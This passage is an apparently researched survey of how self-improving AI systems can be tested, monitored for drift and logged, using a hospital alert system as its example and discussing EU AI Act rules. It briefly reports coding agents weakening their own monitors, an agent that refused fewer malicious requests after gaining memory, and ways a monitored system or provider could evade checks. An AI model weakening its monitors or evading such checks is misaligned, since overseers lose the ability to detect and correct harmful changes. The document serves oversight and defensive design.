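With α at 5%, the probability of accepting at least one worthless update is 40% after testing ten. After a year of weekly ones, it is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the ward system would have accepted between two and three on average. Some of these could be harmful, since a change slightly worse than the current version can also pass the test by chance.

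Many self-improving agents use a much weaker rule, which is to keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested this rule on small language models that revised their own instructions for solving maths problems. The agents reused the same 40 problems in every round, and a separate set of 120 showed whether each accepted change had really helped. In runs where no real improvement was available, the agents accepted 13 to 21 changes each. Between 72% and 100% of these didn't help, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

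One solution is an *error budget*, a limit on the total chance of error that all the tests share. For a year of weekly tests with a total budget of 5%, each test could use α = 0.05 ÷ 52, or about 0.1%. If the number of tests is unknown, the k-th test can use 0.05 ÷ (k × (k + 1)). That gives 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5% however long the system runs.

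Stopping early causes a related problem. If an analyst checks the results after every patient and accepts the update as soon as it looks better, each check adds another chance of a false positive, so an ordinary 5% test ends up with a false positive rate above 5%. A test that is *valid at any stopping time* keeps the rate at or below 5% however often the analyst checks.

ZayxShawn uses a test of this kind based on betting. It ignores cases where both versions succeed or both fail. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the stake isn't expected to grow, and it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The agent therefore accepts the change when the stake reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough (1.5⁸ is about 25.6), but if the new version loses the first case,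 it then needs ten in a row.

In runs with one real improvement hidden among useless changes, agents using the betting test accepted only the real improvement, while 30% to 42% of the changes accepted under the simple rule didn't help. The betting test also needed about 18% fewer evaluations, because it could stop early. On the ward, however, the two versions might disagree about only one deteriorating patient in 20, so it would take about 160 such patients to get eight disagreements.

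### Proof, and what has replaced it

A system that proved every change beneficial before making it would not need to budget for such errors. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that works this way. While the program does its ordinary task, part of it searches for a rewrite of its own code and a proof that making the rewrite now would produce more *utility*, a formal measure of success, than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. Once it finds both, it makes the rewrite, which can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

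The guarantee is unusually strong because the machine must compare making a rewrite now with continuing to search. If a better rewrite were worth waiting for, the machine couldn't prove that it should make this one now. But the proof is only as reliable as its axioms, which describe the hardware, the program and what is known about the environment. For the ward system, somebody would have to write axioms about how patients deteriorate and how nurses respond to alarms.

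The machine also has to reject any change it can't prove is an improvement, including some that would work. It can change its own utility function if the old function rates the change as better, so a bad measure of success could remain in place even when the proof is correct.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. The system can screen proposed changes freely, but before it adopts one it must freeze it, set aside part of the budget, and test it on fresh evidence. Failed and interrupted tests also use up budget, because otherwise the system could restart a test until it passed.

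In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a setting that determined how precisely it calculated areas under curves. When it adopted every change that passed a quick screening, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the statistical test and the shared budget, no runs did, and the program finished by solving 77.7% of tasks instead of 75.8%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the 5% significance level without a shared budget did just as well in this experiment and took fewer comparisons.

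The budget can also make a system too cautious. Wu and colleagues calculated that in one simulated setting, a real improvement had a 28.7% chance of passing at the 5% level but only a 4.6% chance at the level left for the tenth attempt. Feng and colleagues had found the same problem in medical devices. They suggested a full expert review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

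In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) loosen the requirement by limiting the share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse, instead of the chance of ever accepting one. They tested agents on reading and programming tasks for 30 rounds. Under a rule that kept any change that raised the score, 45.6% of accepted updates were no improvement, compared with 2.8% under the new method. Of two versions of Wu and colleagues' approach, one accepted no updates and the other accepted three across all runs.

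The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. The experiments counted an update as unacceptable only if it scored at least ten percentage points below the previous version. Two updates that each lost nine points would take the ward system from 85% to 67% without either one counting as unacceptable. Nothing like this happened in the experiments, where the average worst drop was at most 0.27 points. But the guarantee doesn't rule out bio-creep, so a provider using this method would still need a fixed minimum score.

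An overall score can also hide new errors when an update fixes others. Suppose the ward system catches 85 of every 100 patients who need an alert. An update then catches five of the 15 it used to miss, but misses four of the 85 it used to catch. The catch rate rises to 86%, yet four patients in every 100 lose an alert they would have had.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with two conditions. An update must improve results enough on tasks the system used to fail, and results on tasks it used to succeed at must not change by more than a set amount. If that amount were 2%, the ward update would fail, because it changes the result for 4 of the 85 patients caught before (4.7%). The test treats any permitted change as a possible loss, so a system that is already very good may have too little room to improve to pass.

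| Approach | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber | Each rewrite is better than waiting for another | The axioms are consistent and describe the world correctly |
| ZayxShawn | At most a 5% chance of accepting any one change that is no better | The test cases for that change are a fair sample |
| Wu and colleagues | At most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that is no better | Evidence is valid for every test, and the system can't alter the evaluator |
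| Gao and colleagues | A limit on the expected share of accepted updates that lose more than the tolerance | Reused data flatter the updates by no more than a set amount |
| Cai and colleagues | With high probability, a minimum gain from every adopted update | Test tasks are drawn from the tasks users actually bring |

### Test data that have already been used

All the statistical guarantees depend on test data that don't favour the update. If the ward system proposes 50 updates and tests them all on the same 200 patients, it can gradually adapt to those patients even though it never trains on them. Each accepted update happened to suit them, and the next proposal builds on it.

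An update can improve accuracy on the data used to choose it without improving accuracy on other data. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with an image classifier, the second proposed update improved accuracy by 0.43 percentage points on the images used to choose it. On 25,000 random draws from a separate set, it was 0.016 points less accurate than the current version, so the system rejected it.

Testing each change on fresh data would be safest, but a single ward can't produce enough. Gao and colleagues instead require stronger evidence when the data have been used before. In one set of experiments, 23.3% of the updates accepted without this correction were not improvements, compared with none of those accepted under a strong correction. They don't yet know how to calculate the right strength from the data.

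### Harms that the score leaves out

An update can pass every test and still do harm that nobody measured. The ward system could raise its catch rate by sounding an alarm for nearly every patient, so its test should also count false alarms. Testing only task performance would also miss a loss of caution like the one in Shao and colleagues' agents.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an error budget can't fix a badly chosen objective. Their guarantee also concerns average performance, so it doesn't limit rare disasters. If an update caught two more patients in every 100 but failed completely whenever a sensor sent data in an unusual format, the average might still improve. The provider would have to anticipate that fault and test for it separately.

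### When the system shapes its own test data

The retraining ward system also affects the records used to test it. In the earlier example, because nurses treated the 100 high-risk patients early, only ten deteriorated. An update that lowers these patients' estimated risk from 0.40 to 0.10 matches that rate exactly. The update would therefore score better than the version that prompted the treatment on a test that compares estimates with outcomes.

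A test of the catch rate would work better, because it would show that the updated system sends no alert for the ten patients who deteriorated. But the test would still count only ten missed patients, when 40 would have deteriorated without early treatment. Records from before the hospital installed the system don't have this problem, though they become less representative every year.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, argues that most guarantees about learning systems lapse in this situation because they assume that the data and the evaluator are independent of the learner. The system may still improve, and repeated retraining can stabilize if the system's influence on the data is small enough, but the original proof of improvement no longer applies. His design for self-improving agents builds on Wu and colleagues' test and adds a correction for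 this influence, but he leaves open whether the combined system is safe. He omitted the Wu test from his live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so the agents' gains there aren't evidence that the test works.

### People who approve what they are shown

A human approver could catch some of these problems. Cai and colleagues mention MOSS, which lets agents built on programs such as OpenClaw rewrite their own source code. MOSS tests each change against earlier failures, then requires the user's approval before the new version goes live.

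Approval adds little if the user sees only that the score went up. A person who accepts every such message follows the same rule as ZayxShawn's overconfident agents. The experiments described here used automatic tests, so they don't show how often people would accept updates this way. On the ward, a doctor could judge an update better from the records of the patients who would lose their alerts, and might notice that most of them had the same illness.

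People can also weaken a good test by overriding its result. A manager who wants a promised update might order another test after it fails. If a worthless update has a 5% chance of passing each test, three independent tests raise its chance of passing at least once to about 14%. The provider can prevent this by counting every repeat against the same error budget and requiring someone other than the manager to approve it.

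## Detecting changes that go beyond the limits

An update can pass its acceptance test and still do badly on next month's patients, and a fault or an intruder can change a setting without going through the test. The hospital therefore has to keep checking the ward alert system while it is in use. Software can often check in seconds whether an operational parameter has changed, but checking whether the system's behaviour has changed may take months.

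Neither check can replace the other. Moving the threshold from 0.30 to 0.31 may have no measurable effect, and the catch rate can fall even when no parameter changes, as it did when the invented hospital opened its heart clinic. Both checks also matter legally. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently satisfy the AI Act.

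### Comparing the system with its approved copy

A *cryptographic hash* works like a fingerprint for a file. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. The provider can hash the approved files and store the results elsewhere. A monitor then recomputes the hashes on the live system and compares them with the stored ones.

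This works well for everything on the ward that should stay fixed, such as the weekly routine's code, the file with the limits of 0.25 and 0.35, and the risk model's weights. If one of these hashes changes, the hospital knows at once that something has altered the file, before any patient comes to harm. False alarms are rare, and most happen because someone installed a legitimate update and forgot to record the new hashes.

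A hash is much less useful for checking the threshold, because the threshold is supposed to change. Its file will have a new hash whether the new value is 0.31 or 0.60. The monitor has to read the value and compare it with the permitted range, and it can raise the alarm immediately if the value is 0.36.

Retrained weights have no such range. Their hash can only be used to confirm that the model in use is the one that passed the last acceptance test, which is useful but doesn't measure how well the model works. For a self-description file, a changed hash is a signal for the owner to read the file.

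A monitor that runs only at midnight will miss a threshold that changes to 0.36 at 1 a.m. and returns to its earlier value before noon. The monitor should also run whenever the system loads or saves a setting.

The hospital also can't hash settings or weights that it can't read. Some cloud settings aren't stored in a single file, and *RIVA* (2026) describes AI agents that query a live cloud system to check whether it matches its written specification. This extends the check to those settings, but the hospital then depends on another model's judgement. If a system sends its requests to a language model that another company runs, the hospital can't hash the weights because it never has them.

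### Counting missed patients one at a time

To find out whether behaviour has changed, the hospital has to count outcomes. One old method, which E. S. Page published in 1954, is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running score that goes up with each bad result and down with each good one, but never below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + w)

The weight w compares how likely a result is under the change that the hospital fears with how likely it is at the baseline. Suppose the hospital wants to notice if the catch rate falls from 85% to 80%. A missed patient adds ln(0.20 ÷ 0.15), or 0.288, and a caught patient adds ln(0.80 ÷ 0.85), or −0.061. Six deteriorating patients might give these scores:

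| Patient | Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | 0 − 0.061, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Missed | 0 + 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 3 | Caught | 0.288 − 0.061 | 0.227 |
| 4 | Missed | 0.227 + 0.288 | 0.515 |
| 5 | Missed | 0.515 + 0.288 | 0.803 |
| 6 | Caught | 0.803 − 0.061 | 0.742 |

One miss raises the score by as much as nearly five catches lower it. At the approved catch rate, there are between five and six catches for each miss, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 80%, there are only four catches for each miss, so the score tends to rise.

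The hospital has to decide what score triggers an alarm. By a rough calculation, an alarm level of 3 gives one false alarm per 2,200 deteriorating patients and detects a fall in the catch rate to 80% after about 240 patients on average. Lowering the level to 2 reduces that delay to about 140 patients but gives a false alarm about every 630 patients. With the level at 3, a larger fall, to 70%, would trigger an alarm after only about 65 patients.

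### How long the ward would have to wait

The hospital could instead fix the number of patients in advance and run a single test at the end. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 85% to 80%. The standard formula gives the number of deteriorating patients it needs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.842 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 342

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. With four deteriorating patients a week, as in earlier examples, the ward would need 86 weeks. Pooling several similar wards to reach ten patients a week would shorten this to 34 weeks. By then the system would have missed about 17 more patients than at its approved rate, and the test would still have a one in five chance of failing to detect the change. By contrast, the monitor would detect a forbidden threshold of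 0.36 the next time it read the setting.

Larger falls can be detected much sooner. A drop to 70% takes only 43 patients to detect, or about a month at ten a week. A decline that affects only one group of patients takes longer. If one in ten deteriorating patients has kidney disease, the hospital would need more than six years to see 342 of them.

The ward's threshold can move every week, so a test over 34 weeks may cover 34 settings, and its result describes a mixture of them. A three-week influenza outbreak would bring roughly 30 deteriorating patients. The system would miss an average of four or five of them at a catch rate of 85% and six at 80%, a difference that no statistical method can reliably detect in so few patients. For short-lived changes, the record of the setting is likely to be much better evidence than the outcomes.

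### Moving windows and changed habits

CUSUM needs someone to specify in advance the normal rate and how big a fall matters. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it reports a change and drops the older results.

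This works better for a system that handles thousands of events an hour than for a hospital ward. With 500 patients in each part and an error setting of 5%, the strictest version of the rule detects a change only if the two parts differ by about 15 percentage points or more.

Dropping the older results also lets the standard fall over time, as happens when an acceptance test compares each update only with the last one. After a fall from 85% to 80%, ADWIN treats 80% as normal, so a monitor that enforces an approval should also keep the approved figure. But *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn. Against such a baseline, an agent that has legitimately learned new work will always look abnormal. The hospital can run one monitor against the approved baseline and another against last month's results,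 provided that nobody treats a clean result from the second as proof that the system still meets its approval.

These methods also need tuning, and the tuning may not carry over to another model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a test of rules developed on GPT-4o-mini and applied unchanged to two other language models. CUSUM detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16, but it also gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. A provider that replaces the model in its product will probably need to recalibrate the monitor too.

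Another approach is to watch what the system does without waiting to learn whether it was right. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can cap a learning step, can also compare a system's recent habits with its old ones. Suppose an office assistant used its calendar for 70% of its actions, email for 20% and web searches for 10%. In its last 200 actions the shares were 55%, 25% and 20%. With p as the recent shares, q as the old ones and logarithms to base 2, the divergence is:

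0.55 × log₂(0.55 ÷ 0.70) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 ÷ 0.20) + 0.20 × log₂(0.20 ÷ 0.10) ≈ 0.089 bits

To interpret that number, we need to know how large it gets by chance. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a scheme called RiskGate that estimates this by simulation. It draws 5,000 samples of unchanged behaviour and sets the alarm at the level that only 0.5% of them exceed. For 200 actions of three kinds, that level would be about 0.04 bits, so the assistant's new habits would set off the alarm. RiskGate monitors an agent's last 200 tool calls and its last 300 transaction outcomes separately, and gives each a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to keep the total within 1%.

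An agent can do harm without changing its habits much. In one of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each just below the $5,000 that would require a second approval. After four transfers, the divergence is 0.002 bits, well below the alarm level of 0.085. A separate rule that looks for repeated transfers to one destination stops the fifth, but someone had to think of that rule beforehand.

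### Testing a language model from outside

A company that uses a language model over the internet can send it the same test prompts at intervals and compare the answers with those from when the model was approved. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the answers will vary even if nothing has changed, and the company needs a statistical test to tell whether the model has changed.

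*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test of whether a service is running the same model as a reference copy. In the experiments, the test used an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the service, and as many from the reference copy. It counts how many words or word pieces match, position by position, and checks whether answers from the same source are more alike than answers from different sources. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its median power was 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included compressed weights and hidden watermarks in the text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, which behave almost identically.

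In tests run in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Chance alone would explain one or two. Training a model on computer code also changed its answers to prompts from Wikipedia enough for the test to detect the change more than half the time. This is encouraging for anyone monitoring a model that retrains itself, because the test prompts needn't cover the subject the model has been learning.

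Later tests are cheaper and more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to its most likely choices. They averaged these probabilities over ten requests and compared the averages across 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. They scored each method by its *AUC*, the chance that it rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their method scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. The older test did worse than its 77.4% power might suggest because many of these alterations were tiny, some just a single training step. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method and $146 with the old one.

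The researchers then watched 189 live services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies knows what happened. The method also works only on services that return the probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace did so.

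Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do without them. They look for prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two first words, because even a small change to the weights will make it favor one of them. They ask each of five such prompts 50 times at the start and three times at every later check. Three samples per prompt can be enough because an unchanged model that picks either word half the time has a 25% chance of giving the same word three times in a row on one prompt, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so on all five. The method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. In a 23-day trial on 53 live services, it flagged eight lasting changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a model with an entirely different one.

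A dishonest provider might recognise odd prompts such as a lone "x" and answer them with the old model. Two other tests are harder to spot because they use ordinary prompts, with one answer to each. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer among answers from a local copy of the model, so it works only for models that anyone can download. *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how likely each answer would be under the model the provider claims to use, so it doesn't have to generate comparison answers.

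All of these tests detect a difference, but they can't distinguish a change the system made to itself from one caused by a new graphics card, or a harmful change from an improvement. Someone still has to find out what changed and whether it matters. The tests also cover only the model. To detect a change in an agent's memory or instructions, the owner has to send the prompts through a copy of the whole agent that has the current memory loaded and won't retain any memory of the test.

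### Drift measures for agents

Several 2026 papers propose monitors for agents specifically. The most detailed is the Agent Stability Index, which Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, builds from 12 measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. He averages them within four groups and weights the groups:

index = 0.30 × consistency of responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

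The last group covers output length, new kinds of error and how often people have to step in. Each window of the index covers 50 interactions, and the index signals drift if it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

A weighted average can hide a serious failure. An agent that scored 0.95 in the first three groups and zero in the last would have an index of 0.76 and set off no alarm, even though people were constantly correcting it. The baseline is also doubtful because it comes from the agent's first 20 interactions. If the agent starts badly, it scores well by staying that way. For an agent with an approved version, the measurements from the approval would be a better baseline.

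Rath reports that, in 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels, drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% and appeared after a median of 73 interactions. These results depend on how he programmed the simulated agents to drift. One passage on the study's limitations refers to data from financial services, but the methods describe only simulations. Marín and Chaudhary cite the figure of 73 under the heading of observed data to argue that agents can go wrong within hundreds of operations. They state that they have not measured their own scheme's detection rate, false alarms or speed.

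Other proposals monitor different signals. *DriftGuard* (2026) estimates the risk of each memory an agent retrieves before the agent acts on it. That would be the right time to stop something like the refund habit in Shao and colleagues' simulated shop. *Recursive Governance* (2026) compares an agent's actions with its validated behaviour, and *Nautilus Compass* (2026) looks for prompts that make an agent depart from its intended character. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) tracks changes in what users ask.

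| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Rath | 847 simulated workflows |
| Marín and Chaudhary | Worked examples, with no measurements |
| *Recursive Governance* | A simulation of 17 agents, in which it flagged all seven with added drift and none of the ten others |
| *Nautilus Compass* | An AUC of 0.92 on synthetic prompts, with no long-term study of real users |
| *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* | A live service with hundreds of millions of users |

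The only one of these with a large real deployment doesn't monitor self-made changes. The perfect score in *Recursive Governance* is less impressive because the added drift took the agents to between three and eight times the alarm level. With a poorer method of setting that level, the same monitor flagged three sound agents. The outside tests of language models have a much better record on live services, but they were designed to detect a replaced or altered model. Nobody seems to have shown that a monitor can reliably detect when a deployed agent goes wrong through its own changes.

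### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The ward calculation assumed that the hospital learns promptly whether each patient deteriorated. If staff confirm this in a monthly review of records, every alarm may come up to a month later. The wait can be longer in other fields. Marín and Chaudhary expect the labels for their scheme to arrive hours to months after a decision, because they depend on things like fraud investigations. Counting results as they come in can also mislead, because the patients who deteriorate fastest enter the records first. The hospital can avoid this by waiting the same number of days for each patient before counting the result.

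Early treatment can mislead retraining and acceptance tests, and it also distorts the monitor's figures. Suppose 100 patients would deteriorate without early treatment. The system sends alerts for 85 of them, and treatment prevents deterioration in three-quarters of those, so about 21 deteriorate despite the alert. The 15 patients without an alert all deteriorate. The records now show 36 deteriorating patients, of whom the system caught 21, or 58%. A monitor that compared this with the approved 85% would raise a false alarm, because the system is still working as approved.

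If the nurses then became tired of alarms and started ignoring them, more of the 85 would deteriorate, and the recorded catch rate would rise towards 85% even though care had got worse.

The hospital could count a patient as caught if a nurse judged the alert justified and gave treatment, although that replaces a measured outcome with an opinion. It could test the current model and threshold on records from before the system was in use, which would show whether the system has changed but not whether the patients have. Withholding some alerts at random would give the clearest answer, but few hospitals would or should agree to it. The hospital will probably have to combine imperfect figures, including same-day figures such as the number of alerts and the share of patients on beta blockers.

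### Alarms about the alarm system

The more things a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If the hospital checks five groups of patients and allows each check a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the groups keeps the overall chance to no more than 5%, but makes each check slower to notice a real decline. False alarms are also more common when results come in clusters. During an outbreak, many similar patients arrive together, so a run of misses is more likely than the formulas imply.

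People may stop investigating after several false alarms, just as nurses do with the alerts themselves. In their study of live services, Chauvin and colleagues limited false alarms by reporting a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. That threshold made sense for researchers who were watching 189 services and had no way to confirm the changes, but a hospital can't safely ignore every smaller change.

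It helps to start with a small response. When the CUSUM score reaches 2, the hospital could return the threshold to the approved 0.30 and tell the specialist nurse, then wait to investigate fully until the score reaches 3. If the first alarm was false, the ward would only have had some extra alerts for a few weeks.

### Keeping the monitor out of the system's reach

A monitor, like a limit, is useful only if the system it watches can't change it. OpenAI's two coding agents weakened their monitors during ordinary work. A routine that tries to reduce alarms on the ward might raise the monitor's alarm level, because that also reduces alarms.

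The ward system should therefore have no write access to the monitor's code, the approved hashes, the baseline of 85%, the alarm levels, the schedule of checks or the list of people who receive the monitor's alarms. If the system could delete the specialist nurse's address from that list, the monitor would keep detecting problems but nobody would hear about them. The monitor should also get patients' outcomes directly from the hospital's records, because a system that supplies its own results can leave out its failures.

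The monitor may need to adapt as well, which raises the same question about its own changes. Marín and Chaudhary let RiskGate's automatic controller tighten alarm levels but never loosen them. If it could loosen them, an attacker could gradually make the monitor more tolerant, and it would report a healthy margin while the agent drifted. But under this rule, a monitor that has become too strict stays that way until a person resets it. Their design also includes a routine that learns which alarm level works best and penalises a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed problem. They consider the routine compatible with the rule against loosening, but its penalties clearly favour looser levels, and a hospital would be wise to leave the choice of the best level to a person.

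Finally, the monitor can fail without any interference, for example when its disk fills up or its password expires. The hospital would then get no alarms and might assume nothing was wrong. The monitor should therefore send a short message every hour to a separate computer, which calls someone if the message doesn't arrive.

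## Recording changes and undoing them

When the monitor raises an alarm, someone has to find out what changed and decide whether to change it back. By then the system may have changed the ward's alert threshold several times, so the investigator depends on the records it kept.

### What a change record should contain

In an earlier example, a patient whose estimated risk peaked at 0.32 got no alert because the threshold had temporarily risen from 0.30 to 0.33. The entry for the last upward step might look like this:

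| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration number | 58 (replaces 57) |
| Time | 12 January, 02:00 |
| Parameter | Alert threshold |
| Old value | 0.32 |
| New value | 0.33 |
| Trigger | Weekly alarm count above target |
| Data used | All alarms on the ward, 5 to 11 January |
| Rule that allowed it | Change control plan: steps of up to 0.01 a week, between 0.25 and 0.35 |
| Test result | Caught 164 of 200 deteriorating patients in held-out records (82%); the minimum is 160 |
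| Approver | None required for this change |

The "data used" line would show an investigator that the routine counted every alarm, including the correct ones. The rule shows that the plan allowed the change, so the investigator would next question the people who wrote and approved the plan. The last line also matters because a blank could mean either that nobody had to approve the change or that the software lost the name.

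The hospital also needs to record each decision and the configuration in force at the time. The entry for this patient might read "14 January, 03:10, estimated risk 0.32, configuration 58, no alert". Together, the two entries show why no alert sounded and that the same estimate would have triggered one a week earlier, when the threshold was 0.32. A log of alerts alone would contain nothing about this patient. Recording the configuration number is safer than relying on the time, because an investigator could match a decision to the wrong setting if two computers' clocks differed by ten minutes.

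For a retrained model, the log entry can include a hash of the new weights and identify the data and the training run. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act's logging rule, recommends a unique run number, which lets engineers reconstruct how a model was made. For a self-description file, the entry should include the old and new text and the task the agent was doing. Such a log would probably have shown whether MJ Rathbun wrote "Don't stand down".

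If a person approved the change, the record should include more than their name. Nannini and colleagues want providers of high-risk agents to log the notification the person received, the decision and the reason for it. A reviewer could then tell whether the approver saw which patients were affected or just a message that the score had gone up.

### Protecting the log from later edits

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone alter or delete old ones. Software can make tampering visible by storing a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone changed the new value in entry 58 from 0.33 to 0.32, that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 59. A forger could recalculate every later hash, so the hospital should also send the latest hash to an outside organisation each day.

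This protects existing entries, but it can't guarantee that they are true or that every change has one. The code that enforces the limits should write the entries instead of the threshold routine, because a fault in the routine could corrupt its entries too. The enforcement code can write each entry before it applies the change, and refuse the change if the log doesn't confirm that the entry was saved.

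### How OpenAI lost three months of records

Logs can also fail because of configuration mistakes. OpenAI keeps audit logs that show business customers who has changed their accounts on its API Platform, which lets software use OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, its engineers split a large internal service into smaller ones in November 2025, and one of the new services lacked a correct setting for publishing these logs, so its log events disappeared from then on.

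An unrelated fault had disrupted log monitoring, and OpenAI had no alarm for a drop in the number of events. It learned of the problem from a customer report on 19 February 2026. Engineers fixed the fault less than two and a half hours after opening an incident.

The outage affected 18 types of event, including the creation of access keys, the removal of users and changes to usage limits. OpenAI began rebuilding many of the entries from other data, but it could not recover who had made each change or from which internet address. For six types of event, it could recover only the latest update to each item. If the ward's log had been repaired this way, it would show the latest threshold, 0.30, but not the earlier one, 0.33.

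OpenAI has since added an alarm for unexpected drops in each type of event. That works for a company with a steady stream of events, but the ward's threshold changes once a week at most, and in some weeks not at all. The ward system should therefore write an entry every week, even if only to record that the threshold is still 0.30, so that a missing entry would be a sign of trouble.

### Snapshots and replay

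A *snapshot* is a saved copy of all a system's operational parameters at one moment. For an agent, this includes the memory, instructions, tools and permissions as well as the model. When Shao and colleagues gave a coding agent a memory, it refused far fewer malicious requests, even though its weights had not changed. An investigator with copies of only the weights would have found no difference between the agent with the memory and the agent without it.

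With a snapshot, an investigator can *replay* a decision by giving the saved version the same inputs. One run is enough for the ward system, because it always gives the same answer to the same data. Replaying an agent's decision is harder. The web pages it read may have changed, so the log has to include their contents, and the investigator has to disconnect the agent's tools so that it doesn't send the same email twice. A language model may also answer differently each time.

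Nannini and colleagues base an argument about EU law on this last difficulty. Suppose a shop's agent grants a refund that it refused in a similar case last month. The agent may have drifted, or it may always have granted some of these requests by chance. With snapshots, the shop could give each version the same request 100 times. If last month's version grants 30 refunds and today's grants 32, the difference could easily be due to chance. If today's version grants 60, the agent has changed.

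Without snapshots, the shop can't run last month's version at all. Nannini and colleagues conclude that drift and ordinary variation then become indistinguishable, and that substantial modification becomes "unmeasurable by design". They therefore want providers to treat an agent's changing state as part of its versioned design. They propose a minimum for compliance:

- snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals
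- continuous comparison of its behaviour with the assessed baseline
- automatic detection of drift beyond set limits, which triggers a reassessment
- a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification

A company without a snapshot of the approved version can still measure some changes if it saved that version's answers to a set of test prompts. It can compare them with today's answers, as outside tests of language models do. But this only works for prompts it thought of beforehand, whereas a snapshot would let it test the exact request a customer is complaining about.

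Snapshots taken at intervals miss any changes made between them, so the provider also needs the change log. With both, it can reconstruct the configuration at any moment. These records take up storage, and they reduce privacy somewhat because old copies of an agent's memory may contain customer details that the agent has since deleted.

### What the AI Act requires providers to log

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations that may make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. The rule takes effect with the other high-risk obligations.

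The article specifies what a log entry must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those systems must log when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The article doesn't require the ward system to store the old and new values of its threshold, but a provider probably couldn't identify a substantial modification without them.

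The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard that CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) released for comment in May 2026, has a section on events that indicate potential substantial modifications. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not occur, which would cover an alert that never sounded. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. A hospital that deleted its logs after 90 days would fail this requirement if a patient's injury took a year to discover.

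The standard would also have providers log more than the system's own settings. According to VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, the standard distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as performance or data, from changes in external factors, such as users or the environment. The opening of the heart clinic would count as an external change, which a log of thresholds alone would miss.

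CEN's definition of traceability fits learning systems poorly. It describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system was operating "in conformity with the version placed on the market". The ward system was placed on the market with a threshold of 0.30. Under a literal reading, a threshold of 0.33 doesn't conform to that version, so the provider has to read "version" as including the approved plan for changes. This seems the sensible reading because the Act allows planned learning, but the definition doesn't state it explicitly.

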